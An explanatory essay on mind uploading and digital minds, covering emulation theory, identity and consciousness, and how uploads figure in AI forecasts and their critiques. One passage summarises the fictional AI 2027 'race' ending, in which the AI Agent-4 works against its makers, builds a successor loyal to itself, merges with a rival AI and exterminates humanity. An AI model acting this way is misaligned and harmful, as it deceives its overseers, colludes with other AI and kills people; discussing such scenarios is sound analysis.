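# Mind uploading and digital minds in visions of the AI future, and the case that they are impossible

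## What mind uploading is and what its possibility would require

Mind uploading is the proposal to record a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software, with the aim of continuing that person's mind. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the technology remains almost entirely theoretical. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. They then follow it through science fiction such as Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the inhabitants' minds between bodies. Engineers took up the idea in the late 1980s. In a 1989 technical report, Ralph Merkle examined what mapping the connections of a human brain would require and predicted that a complete analysis was only a few decades away.

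Uploads now appear in many accounts of a future with advanced AI, both hopeful and terrible. Accelerationists want AI and related technology to advance as fast as possible, while people informally called "doomers" think advanced AI is likely to destroy or disempower humanity. Critics reply that uploading is impossible, but they mean different things by "impossible". Some mean that it would violate a law of physics, others that scanning a brain is too difficult, and a few that the idea of moving a mind makes no sense.

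Sandberg and Bostrom's report, subtitled *A Roadmap*, is still the usual starting point for the technical questions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses its definitions and measures progress from its date. The roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The aim was to identify the technologies that uploading would need and the points at which the plan might fail. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a rule that Nick Szabo had named "falsifiable design", under which anyone who proposes a technology that does not yet exist must list its untested assumptions and experiments that would test them. The participants avoided theory of mind, personal identity and ethics because they thought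 those discussions would go better once people knew more about the brain. The roadmap therefore deals mainly with whether a brain could run on a computer, and barely addresses whether anyone would survive the move.

### Uploads and digital minds

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. An emulation might behave and learn as humans generally do without having any particular person's memories or skills. An upload is a whole brain emulation of a particular person.

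A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, Caviola and Saad (2025) defined the term broadly enough to include AI systems as well as brain simulations. An AI model could therefore be a digital mind without being an upload if it had experiences but was not copied from anyone's brain. An upload that ran perfectly but had no experiences would not be a digital mind.

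The respondents' median estimate of the probability that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences was 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for a machine-learning system. Yet they gave machine learning a 50 percent chance of producing the first digital mind, and brain simulation only 15 percent. As Caviola and Saad point out, the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the comparison between the routes is more informative than the absolute figures.

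### Emulation and simulation

Everyday speech uses "simulation" for almost any computer model. Here the word has a narrower sense. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the inner causes that produce them, whereas an emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes from step to step by a rule f under inputs I, and let a rule g turn the state into an output O:

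x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has a state X(t) and rules F and G of its own. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. To emulate the system, it must also have F = f, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, and no model of a chaotic system can strictly meet even the weaker standard, because a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. But brains are also noisy, and people think coherently despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires the model's error to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

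Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in that person's style and express their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so nobody can reconstruct the writer's brain from it.

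Even a complete record of a person's experiences and actions may not contain enough information to specify the connections in their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime's log would hold less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between its cells. If all those bits were used to record the strengths of the connections, there would be fewer than two bits for each connection and none left to record which cells it joins.

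The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is more hopeful about what he calls reconstructive uploading. He thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a person from brain scans, video, writings and other people's testimony, because the common structure of human brains narrows the possibilities. But common structure cannot supply the childhood memory missing from the diary, because only that child had it. The proposal is most convincing when the records include detailed images of the brain, but it is then a kind of scanning.

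### How an upload would be made

Neurons, the brain's signaling cells, send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fiber called the axon. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, it usually releases a chemical that makes the other neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies between synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that link them. In a living animal the map soon goes out of date, because brains learn and remember through plasticity, in which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish. An emulation therefore needs both the wiring at one moment and the rules by which the wiring changes. Without those rules, an upload might have a lifetime of memories but be unable to form lasting new ones.

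Many people expect destructive scanning to come first. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers first record neurons in the living brain, because the wiring alone does not show how each cell behaves. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Modelers then write equations for the cells and synapses, tune them until they reproduce the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that provides sensory input and can move. As of late 2025, complete maps at this resolution existed only for small organisms such as roundworms and fruit flies.

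Neuroscience has no theory of how brain tissue produces thought, but Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator may not need one. If someone had a database of the brain's parts and knew the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, the behavior of the whole should follow, even if nobody understood it. They acknowledge that the work requires some knowledge of function, since researchers must be able to tell relevant data from irrelevant data and test the result.

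Gradual replacement would avoid slicing the brain. Chalmers describes a tiny device that attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to imitate it, and then takes over its job. That device or others like it would repeat the process until no biological neurons remained. The person could stay awake throughout, with no moment at which one brain stops and another starts. Chalmers regards this as the safest way to upload. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that it might calm fears about losing consciousness or identity, but doubt that it will be the first method developed. The devices would have to scan a living, changing organ while connecting to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimeter, and anyone who could build them could use the same technology to take a brain apart and scan it.

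Chalmers also considers scanning that leaves the original brain unharmed, though he saw no technology for it on the horizon. Such scanning would lead to branching, where one person has two or more equally good successors, such as a surviving original and an upload.

### Functionalism and substrate independence

Whether a running emulation would have a mind depends on what minds are. According to functionalism, a mental state such as pain is defined by its causes and by its effects on behavior and other mental states, regardless of what the system is made of. According to biological naturalism, a rival view, consciousness depends on properties of living systems that a program does not reproduce.

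Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. Functionalists generally accept it, provided that silicon can fill the same functional roles as neurons.

Computational functionalism, the version of functionalism most relevant to computers, is the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. Accepting it does not settle whether an upload would be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that a computational functionalist may hold that the processing has to be analog, which would exclude ordinary digital machines. Someone who rejects the theory may still think a digital machine could be conscious if its hardware had the right architecture.

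### Six claims in one sentence

"Uploading is possible" runs together at least six claims:

1. No law of physics forbids it.
2. Someone can record the detail that the job needs.
3. Engineers can turn the record into a model that runs.
4. The running system is conscious.
5. It is the same person whose brain went into the scanner.
6. All this comes soon enough to matter, whether to people now alive or to the course of AI.

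Ordinary usage makes it easy to move from one to another without noticing. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which collects the views of six brain researchers at MIT, uses both "consciousness transfer" and "whole brain emulation" for the hypothetical procedure. "Transfer" presupposes that the result is conscious and is the same person, while "emulation" implies neither.

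Sandberg and Bostrom separate the claims by defining grades of success. Their scale starts with a complete scan and runs through a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, to the emulation of an individual. Above that are an emulation that can fill a human social role, one that has subjective states, and one that counts as a continuation of the original person. They include these last three for completeness, say that it is not obvious how they relate to the rest, and confine the roadmap to the earlier grades. Chalmers takes up two questions that the roadmap leaves out. To decide whether he would survive uploading, he asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him.

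A biological naturalist can accept every technical claim on the list. The upload might remember the original's childhood home, argue like the original and do the original's job without feeling anything. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation up to this point needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Its economic effects would not depend on having a theory of consciousness.

A conscious upload would not necessarily be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin has the same kind of conscious states as he does, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) treats copied simulations the same way, counting two physically distinct systems with the same relevant organization as two instances of a conscious process, just as two similar brains are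 not one person.

Asking the upload would not settle whether it is the original person either. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival. One respondent remarked that "identity is as identity does", since a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. That is true, but a mere copy would express the same enthusiasm even if the original person had died.

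The philosophical claims about uploading are conditional, so doubts about the technology don't refute them. Someone who is sure that no scanner will ever capture a human brain can still hold that a running copy, if there were one, would be conscious, or would be the same person. A law of physics that ruled out either recording a brain or running the copy would make uploading impossible, but even that would not refute the conditional claims. If uploading arrives late, that refutes only predictions that it would arrive sooner. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave median probabilities of 90 percent that digital minds of some kind are possible in principle, 73 percent that one will ever be created, and 50 percent that one will be created by 2050.

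For a person who hopes to survive by uploading, however, all the claims have to be true. Suppose someone gives each of the first five an 80 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three, before considering timing. A critic needs to refute only one claim to defeat that hope, but objections about consciousness and identity can't show that no upload will ever run.

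### Three kinds of impossibility

The word "impossible" can mean three things here. Something is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself, like a square with five sides. It is physically impossible if the description makes sense but the laws of nature rule it out, like a spaceship that travels faster than light. It is practically impossible if the laws of nature allow it but nobody has the means to do it, like a crewed flight to another star today. Only practical impossibility can be overcome with better tools and more money.

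Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds were possible "in principle", and at least one respondent objected that this could mean either logically possible or possible under the laws of nature. Campero and colleagues draw a related distinction among 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines. Some are objections to computational functionalism and leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious. Others are reasons to think a conscious digital machine is improbable, because the right organization would be hard to achieve. The strongest are arguments that no digital machine could be conscious, and only these, if sound, would establish impossibility.

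It is sometimes hard to tell whether an obstacle would make uploading physically impossible or only practically impossible. Uploading depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: above some level of detail, the brain's behavior must not depend on exactly what happens below, just as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. They write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. But they also think that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly succeed, so the lack of such a level would show only that emulation needs a hopeless amount of measurement and computing. That would make uploading practically impossible, perhaps permanently. It would be physically impossible if quantum mechanics also prevented anyone from measuring the particles well enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that at that level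 of detail, measurement may be the main obstacle, more than computing power.

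## How uploads and digital minds figure in forecasts of an AI future

If uploading were impossible, how much that mattered would depend on what people want uploads for. Some hope to outlive their bodies, while others imagine workers whom an employer can copy, or a civilization that can live in other star systems. Several of the best-known forecasts of a future with advanced AI mention uploading in only a sentence or two, or not at all.

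### Outliving the body

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave mind uploading its best-known early description in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient and writes a program that models the outermost layer of the brain. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the model and check that nothing changes. Once the patient agrees, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the program gets an artificial one. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern and that the patient would survive because the pattern continues in the program.

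The inventor Ray Kurzweil made uploading part of a larger forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He hopes medicine will keep people alive until the singularity, when rapidly improving machines will have transformed human life beyond recognition and people can merge with them. Both men see uploading as a way for a particular person to survive the failure of the body, since software does not age and a person who existed as software could keep a backup.

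This use of uploading demands the most, since the program must also be the same person who went in for surgery. Cheap computing would meet only a small part of that demand. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, Moravec and Kurzweil typically use the price of computing to judge how close we are to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in intelligence that might begin with either AI or uploads. Kurzweil's marker is the point at which $1,000 buys what he estimates is enough processing power to simulate a human brain. Computing at that price would help run an uploaded brain, but the person's original brain would still have to be scanned.

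Chalmers sees uploading as a way to avoid being left behind by machines, a motive that has little to do with death. He thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their "biological core" entirely, either by gradual replacement or by scanning followed by enhancement. Uploading therefore becomes more urgent as AI improves. The person would have to survive the enhancements as well as the transfer, whereas Moravec's operation involves only the transfer.

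### An economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson asks what would happen if researchers learned to scan human brains and run them on computers before anyone built an AI with general human abilities. He calls these emulated people "ems" and supposes that they arrive within about a century. Hanson takes their existence as given and applies standard economics and other mainstream science, mainly to forecast what their world would be like rather than to advocate for it.

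Most of Hanson's results follow from the fact that ems can be copied. Suppose a year of an accountant's work sells for $50,000, and the hardware and electricity to run one more copy of a good accountant cost $5,000. Anyone with access to the software can profit by running more copies, until the extra accountants push the wage down to about $5,000. Hanson therefore expects em wages to fall close to subsistence, which for an em is the cost of the hardware and electricity it runs on. In his scenario, most ems are short-lived "spurs", copies made to do a single task.

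Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it gets through an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds and a year in under nine hours. The economy might double every month, which would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. That growth would look explosive to an outsider but sluggish to a typical em, for whom a month lasts about 83 years. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems living in it.

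The economist Bryan Caplan found the monthly doubling the hardest claim in the book to believe, and also argued that ems would be copies of the most docile people available. Hanson rejected both criticisms. He expects people who stay biological to live off investments in the em economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because such clever and fast uploads should find a way to take the income for themselves, leaving biological humans to depend on their charity or die out. Hanson's forecast does require property rights to hold up against ems who outnumber and outthink biological humans, and who would experience about eleven months in the eight hours a human sleeps.

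Hanson's forecast requires emulation to arrive before AI can do most jobs, and that order now looks doubtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Complete wiring maps of brains still existed only for small animals. If AI can do a job first, employers have little reason to pay for an emulated person to do it.

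### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew on Hanson's book but doubts that a real world of uploads would look much like the one it describes. He writes of "digital people", and asks the reader to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person, in a virtual environment, that reacts to events there just as the person would. He mostly assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, and asks what would follow.

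Fiction about uploads tends to concentrate on immortality, which Karnofsky considers "small potatoes" compared with the other effects. Like Hanson, he expects enormous economic growth from copying and speed. He adds that copies would allow experiments on human lives. Someone considering meditation could make a copy, let it practice for several years at high speed, and ask how it went. Social scientists today have to compare people who differ in many ways, but two copies of one person would differ only in what had happened to them since the split.

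Digital people could also live wherever a computer can run. Most of the galaxy lacks the air, food and protection from radiation that biological settlers need, but it has plenty of the energy, raw materials and room that computers need. Karnofsky therefore thinks the population might become extremely large.

Karnofsky is more worried about how long such a society might stay the same. Its members need not age or die, and whoever controls the virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever something they wanted to preserve, such as who was in power, began to change. By then, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to interfere. The same method could also protect basic rights for as long as the computers lasted. Overall, he thinks digital people could make the future very good or very bad.

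He attributes all these effects to the ability to duplicate human minds and the ability to control what they experience. Any technology that provided both would have the same effects, and he allows that digital people might be descendants of humanity who are very different from anyone alive today. He uses uploads as his example mainly because they are easy to picture. Unlike Hanson, he expects advances in AI to come first and lead to digital people.

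### Bostrom's arithmetic

Karnofsky is vague about the size of the population. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the brain emulation roadmap with Sandberg, had already given figures in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated how many potential lives are lost for each century that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

His more cautious estimate counts only biological people. He takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars and supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than now live on Earth:

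10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people at any one time

If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10²³ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10¹⁴.

For simulated people he replaces the number who could live around a star with the number of minds that its energy could run. He takes from the technical literature an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he puts the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Simulating enough of an environment for the person to live in adds little to the bill. Then:

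10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds per star

10¹³ stars × 10²⁵ minds per star = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

A century's delay now costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second with Bostrom's rounding.

The second total is 10¹⁵ times the first. If both estimates are roughly right, biological people would make up about one part in a quadrillion of the possible population, and anyone adding up the value of the future would be counting almost only digital minds. Large errors in the inputs would barely change this. If a mind needs a hundred thousand times more computing than Bostrom assumes, 10³³ of them could still exist. The simulated total would fall to the biological one only if a single mind needed 10³² operations per second.

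Doubts about consciousness don't weaken the argument much either, if one multiplies numbers by probabilities. Someone who gave digital minds a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious would still expect 10²⁹ conscious ones, a million times the biological figure. But that result is at least as much a reason to doubt the method as to favor digital minds, because under the same method any sufficiently large promise would outweigh everything else, even at odds of one in a billion.

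The sum also won't persuade someone who doesn't regard an unlived life as a loss. Bostrom addresses it mainly to utilitarians who count possible people equally with actual ones, and he concludes that they should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, which is one percent of a billion. People who count only those already alive have more reason to hurry, because they and their friends will otherwise die before the benefits arrive. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use Bostrom's phrase for what humanity would lose if expansion failed, rather than for what is lost by postponing it.

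Bostrom uses the human brain to estimate how much computing a mind requires, but the calculation doesn't involve scanning a brain. In it, an AI with experiences of its own would count for as much as an upload.

### Accelerationists and the "biological substrate"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online accelerationist movement. Beff (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out its reasoning in a list of short points. (The full pseudonym is Beff Jezos, and the person behind it is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.)

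Beff argues from thermodynamics that matter out of equilibrium tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and that futures in which it has done so are exponentially more likely. In this view, life is one result of the tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it. Capitalism is another faster version, because it directs resources to the organizations that use them best. Beff concludes that people should go along with the "will of the universe" and help civilization to grow. Most of the available energy lies beyond the solar system. To reach it, consciousness and intelligence "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates", and e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

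A commenter on the post saw its weak point, which is that even if physics does favor futures that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone should want one. Suppose a doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil, and explains the nitrogen cycle to her. The chemistry may be correct, but it gives her no reason to forgo treatment.

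Beff never mentions scanning a brain, preserving anyone's memories or surviving death, though critics could easily take "transduced" to mean uploading. Other passages suggest that Beff has successors to humanity in mind. Beff compares fear of AI to a species' fear of "evolutionary forks", and objects to transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, when people treat it as the only moral way forward. A conscious AI that wasn't a copy of any person would serve these purposes equally well. The notes also say that civilization should "acquire" substrate independence, but in the sense that matters for uploading, substrate independence is a claim about minds that is true or false whatever anyone builds.

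Beff needs the successors to be conscious, since otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy the stars. To the worry that AI might produce "zombies", highly intelligent systems with no experiences, he replies that evolution and thermodynamics would put them at a disadvantage. But if an unconscious system could do the same work with less energy, his reasoning would favor the zombie. He suggests that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. That would answer the objection if true, but the notes give no evidence for it.

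### Brain scans after the end of the world

Uploads, or at least the material for them, also appear in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe. *AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. That successor later makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a single system, Consensus-1, replaces them both and fills much of the world with factories.

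In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans an obstacle. It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035, the scans are in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants.

The scans don't affect the plot, since humanity would still be dead and the machines would still have succeeded if the robots had left the bodies alone. "Revival" does presuppose that a scan of a dead brain can capture what matters about a person, but no one in the story runs the scans, so they are only records and nobody wakes up.

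Two abilities that Hanson gave to ems, copying and speed, drive the story. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each does about a year of thinking every week. They are AI programs, made without scanning a human brain. The plot doesn't require them to be conscious either, since an AI without any experiences could run the factories and release the weapons in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AI of this kind and that their median estimates were somewhat later, but a change of date would not give the brain scans a larger role in the story.

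### Copies that suffer

In another kind of catastrophe, the uploads are the victims. Carrigan, in *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture*, reproduces a passage that Adam Becker quotes in his critical book *More Everything Forever*. The speaker points out that nobody will emulate a brain correctly at the first attempt. Even a small mismatch between the signals from the eyes and the ears produces something like seasickness, and an early emulation would contain many such errors. Researchers might therefore create thousands or millions of beings "that are probably suffering horribly", then switch them off and try again. Carrigan is struck that anyone could treat this as an implementation detail.

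Karnofsky worries that people might deliberately abuse digital people. If the law let server owners run anything on their machines, including a copy of a person, they could experiment on copies or force them to work. Someone might publish a copy of a person online, as programmers publish code, and anyone with a server could then abuse it. Copying, which makes digital people so productive, would also increase the number of victims, and they could not escape by dying.

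Both fears depend on the emulations being conscious, so a critic who is certain that no program can have experiences has no reason to share these fears and would need a different objection to the experiments. Personal identity doesn't matter here, because a copy can be in pain even if it is not the original person. The worry about trial and error applies even if uploading never succeeds, since a research project that produced thousands of damaged minds and was then abandoned would be worse for the victims than one that worked the first time.

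### Uploads as a way out

Some of the people most afraid of AI have placed hope in uploading. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. They think nobody can yet solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both men believe that humanity should first pursue human cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at humanity's current level of ability.

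Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human beings start with an advantage. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people as "pre-aligned" because the cleverest humans have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might also learn to notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think present-day researchers would fail mainly because they don't notice this. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the two don't expect them to win a race against AI development. They say the first step is to shut down the development of frontier AI.

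That page doesn't mention uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares are referring there to biological enhancement, which they currently consider the most promising strategy for the period after a shutdown. Their list of resources for would-be collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, includes articles on embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but no title in it mentions uploading.

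Yudkowsky has not dropped the idea, though. In January 2026 he debated the futurists Anders Sandberg, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. According to a summary of the event, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Sandberg proposed brain emulation as a slow and messy alternative to today's AI, and Yudkowsky was more receptive to this than to other proposals. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of themselves, watch what happened, and continue step by step until they were clever enough to solve alignment. All four speakers were active around the turn of the century on the Extropians mailing list, where much of today's transhumanist thinking began, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). This shared background helps explain why people who disagree so completely about AI can agree that uploading is possible.

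For this purpose uploads have an advantage over people with edited genes, since one can keep an unmodified copy for comparison and restore it if the modification goes wrong. Their disadvantage is that "pre-aligned" describes a human brain, and applies to an emulation only to the extent that the emulation is faithful and the modifications are small. Uploads could do the research without being conscious or being the same people as the originals, although whether they were conscious would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat them. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a related proposal to upload alignment researchers and simply run them faster.

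### How central uploading is

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written both a hopeful forecast and a worried one, and uploading is marginal in each. The hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), describes what might happen in the five to ten years after AI becomes more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei expects such AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into that period. He deliberately leaves out uploading, which he thinks is "almost certainly possible in principle", because he expects technical and social difficulties to delay it beyond that period even with powerful AI. By his estimate of how much AI speeds up research, uploading would be more than 50 to 100 years of ordinary research away, although AI might not reduce the social difficulties at the same rate.

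*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's long essay about danger, mentions uploads in one sentence. It lists them among the indirect effects of rapid progress in biology. Amodei writes that they "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but also carry risks he finds "disquieting", which he doesn't specify. The emphasis differs from that of his 2024 essay because the earlier essay was about benefits that might come soon, not because he had changed his mind.

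In these essays, AI and biology could provide most of what attracts people to uploads, without any uploading. The copying and speed would come from powerful AI, which Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also suggests that biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and that people who live that long might benefit from further advances that let them live as long as they want. Someone who only wants to avoid dying of old age could then do so in their own body.

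Uploads are therefore central for only a few of these authors. They are the subject of Hanson's forecast. For people who follow Moravec in hoping to leave the body behind, uploading is the goal, and no AI can replace it because the AI would be somebody else. Kurzweil is a less clear case, since he could also rely on medicine and a gradual merger with machines. Karnofsky's argument requires minds that can be copied and whose surroundings can be controlled. Uploads are his main example, but he allows for other kinds.

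Yudkowsky and Soares treat uploading as one of several ways to make humanity smarter, though it is not the one they have promoted lately. Amodei's essays and the race ending of *AI 2027* include uploading, but nothing else in them depends on it.

Bostrom's larger total and Beff's program need digital minds but not uploads. Without experiences there would be no lives for Bostrom to count and no "light of consciousness" for Beff to carry to the stars, but the experiences need not belong to anyone who was ever born. Much current research also separates digital minds from uploads. Lucius Caviola, who ran the survey on digital minds with Saad, has launched Cambridge Digital Minds to study the social and ethical consequences of digital minds. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a roundup of recent work in the field, lists that initiative beside a new nonprofit for research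 on AI consciousness and covers brain emulation separately, as a development in brain-inspired technology.

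## Which of these forecasts depend on uploading

A critic who rejects one of these forecasts on the grounds that uploading is impossible must first show that the forecast depends on uploading. The science journalist Adam Becker wrote one of the two best-known critiques of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote the other. All three treat uploading as one part of a larger belief system, so an objection to uploading may leave most of that system unaffected.

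### Becker and technological salvation

Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, attacks what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that technology will solve every human problem, including death. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes Ray Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, who died in 1970. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and papers. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and his own memories, which tiny robots would collect from his brain. The AI would write a program that talks and behaves as his father did. Kurzweil admits one could argue the program would not be his father. If Kurzweil himself dies too soon, he wants robots to sort through his belongings and scan his frozen corpse.

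Becker replies that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, or how to build an AI that could use such material to simulate a dead person's conversation perfectly. Both objections are about current abilities. The second is weaker now that language models can imitate a person's writing, though not perfectly. The first still holds and is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, but people may yet learn how to collect memories.

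The physicist Richard Jones, who reviewed the book favorably in Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, warns against calling anything impossible unless a scientific law forbids it. In an earlier post, *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he says it is very unlikely that anyone now reading will be uploaded. He is also skeptical that anyone ever will be, but much less certain. Becker is similarly careful about Mars, telling Truthdig in *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* only that people "might never" live there.

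Becker's argument about computing also applies to the forecasts' dates. Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip speed about every 18 months, as one case of a general "law of accelerating returns" that leads to the singularity by 2045. In the StarTalk podcast episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker answers that exponential trends always end. Chipmakers kept this one going by spending more and more on each doubling, and they can't make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom. He considers Moore's law already over. Grossman's (2025) review of *More Everything Forever* lists Becker's other objections, including limited resources and how little anyone understands about the brain. Becker concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do whatever people can, is a long way off at best.

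That conclusion looks less certain now that AI does most of the programming at a company like Anthropic. Computers have also kept getting more powerful since transistors began shrinking more slowly, because manufacturers use more chips. But even if Becker were right about both chips and AGI, uploading would take longer and cost more.

Many of Becker's objections assume that the technology works and give reasons to oppose it. In passages that Carrigan reproduces, Becker calls Kurzweil's hope of turning the universe into a computer "the end of nature" and "colonialism on a universal scale", because the machines would consume whole galaxies. People living inside such a computer would also be at the mercy of whoever programmed it.

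### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a loose group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. As Brennan explains in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humanity to settle space and to create or become minds very unlike today's. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists study how to reason better, effective altruists look for the best ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

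Torres, a former longtermist, regards all this as a "profoundly dangerous" ideology and a secular religion whose followers want to build heaven themselves. In Torres's view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same utopian movement and disagree about how to reach paradise safely. Torres worries most about the harm people might excuse in order to reach it. Torres argues that, for a longtermist, the worst part of a fatal AI disaster would be the trillions of people never born, rather than the eight billion killed, and that someone with this view might sacrifice living people for the sake of future ones.

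Uploads are one possible source of those trillions. Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that longtermists imagined humanity might spread across the stars, or upload copied humans into virtual environments. Spreading across the stars doesn't require uploading.

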